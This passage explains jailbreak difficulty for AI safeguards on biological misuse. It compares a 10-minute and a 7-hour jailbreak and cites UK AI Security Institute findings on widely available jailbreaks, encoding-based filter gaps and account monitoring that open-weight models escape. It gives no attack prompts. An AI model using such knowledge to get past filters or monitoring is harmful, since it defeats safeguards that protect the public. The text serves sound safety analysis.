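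The 40-fold difference is between two systems and is not a general rate of progress. It also partly reflects what attackers already knew, since the 10-minute jailbreak relied on a publicly known weakness. If the 7-hour jailbreak were published, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find, even on the same model. It also found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. In a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language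 or encoding that its less capable filter cannot.

A longer search gives the provider more time to suspend the attacker or fix the weakness before the search succeeds. Account monitoring can detect seven hours of failed attempts. Providers can't intervene this way when attackers run open-weight models in private.
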